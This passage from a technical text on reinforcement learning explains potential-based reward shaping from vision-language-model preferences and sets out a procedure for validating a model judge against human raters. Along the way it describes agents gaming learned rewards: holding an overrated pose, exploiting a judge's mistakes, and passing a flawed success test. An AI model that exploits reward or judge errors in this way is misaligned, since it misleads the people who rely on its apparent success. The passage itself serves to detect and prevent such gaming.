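If a task has a trusted test of success, a designer can use a model's preferences to speed up learning without letting them redefine the goal. The method is *potential-based reward shaping*. A potential function Φ(s) estimates how promising a state s is. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives the true reward plus

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor. Over an episode that starts in s₀ and ends after T steps, these extra rewards add up to

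γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀),

because all the potentials in between cancel out. If the final state has a potential of zero, the total is −Φ(s₀). The agent cannot change this amount by acting differently, so the best policies are the same with or without the shaping, even if Φ is wrong.

For example, suppose a model overrates a pose, giving it a potential of 0.8 while the states around it get 0.1. With γ = 0.99, the agent receives a reward of 0.99 × 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.69 for entering the pose, −0.008 for each further step in it, and −0.70 for leaving it. The agent therefore cannot increase its reward by holding the pose, whereas it could with RL-VLM-F.

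Müller and Kudenko learned Φ from the preferences of two small vision-language models, whose labels were 48% to 75% accurate across seven robot tasks. Adding RL-VLM-F's learned reward directly to the true reward interfered with learning on three of the five tasks where the labels were better than chance. Shaping with Φ made learning faster than the true reward alone on all five, and slightly faster on the other two, where the labels were no better than chance.

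In another experiment, artificial labels of known accuracy replaced the model's labels on a door-opening task. Learning became more efficient once the labels were about 60% accurate. Even when every label was wrong, the agents learned to open the door, although more slowly at first. But the artificial errors were random, whereas a real model tends to repeat its mistakes. The guarantee covers which policies are best, but not how long an agent takes to find one.

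The method also needs a true reward, which limits its use in this field. Sporting driving, for example, has no success test to serve as one. Where a true reward exists, the method preserves any gaps in it along with the goal. If the success test accepts a thrown package, throwing the package remains as good a solution as before.

### Checking a judge

Published accuracy figures are a weak guide to a new task, so it is worth testing the judge on policies from the search itself. The evidence above suggests the following procedure:

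1. Draw about 100 pairs of policies, some close in quality and some very unequal. Have at least two people judge each pair from the same report that the model gets, without seeing its verdicts.
2. Measure how often the people agree with each other. If they often disagree, clarify the instruction or improve the report before testing the model.
3. Ask the model about each pair in both orders. Count how often its verdict changes, and how often it agrees with the people.
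4. Show the model some certain failures, and count how many it passes. The methods from *RoboReward* can produce them from successful runs, by cutting the recording short or changing the instruction.
5. Choose a different model for the final evaluation, and check some of its verdicts against people or measurements.
6. Repeat the first three steps with new policies after several rounds.

If the model agrees with people on a share p of n pairs, the 95% interval is approximately

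p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

A result of 74 out of 100 pairs has a margin of error of nine points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 65% to 83%. With 25 pairs, the margin would be 17 points, and with 400 it would be four. The real uncertainty is greater if the same few policies appear in many pairs, because misjudging one policy can then cause several errors.

The model's result is easier to interpret alongside the rate at which people agree with each other. The racing judge's 74% was close to that rate. If people agreed on 95% of pairs, the same 74% would mean that the model was missing faults they could easily see, and it might need simulator data, more frames or better knowledge of the task.

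The test for false passes doesn't need many recordings. If the model passes none of 60 recordings that are certain to show failure, its false-pass rate on failures of that kind is probably below 5%. Natural failures can be harder to recognise, so the sample should include some too.

The final evaluation needs a different model from the one that judged policies during the search, because a search selects policies that its own judge overrates. But the models in *HumanSightBench* shared many failures, and Reward Design Agent's judge and evaluator may both have accepted a basketball policy that never scored. People should therefore look at some of the final policies, especially where the evaluator is confident and the measurements look odd.

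The later checks matter because the policies change. A judge that can tell a robot that falls over from one that walks may be worse at choosing between two that both walk. The later policies also come from rewards that this judge has already favoured, so they are more likely to exploit its mistakes. With 100 independent pairs in each check, a fall in agreement from 74% to 60% would be barely statistically significant, so a smaller decline could easily be missed.
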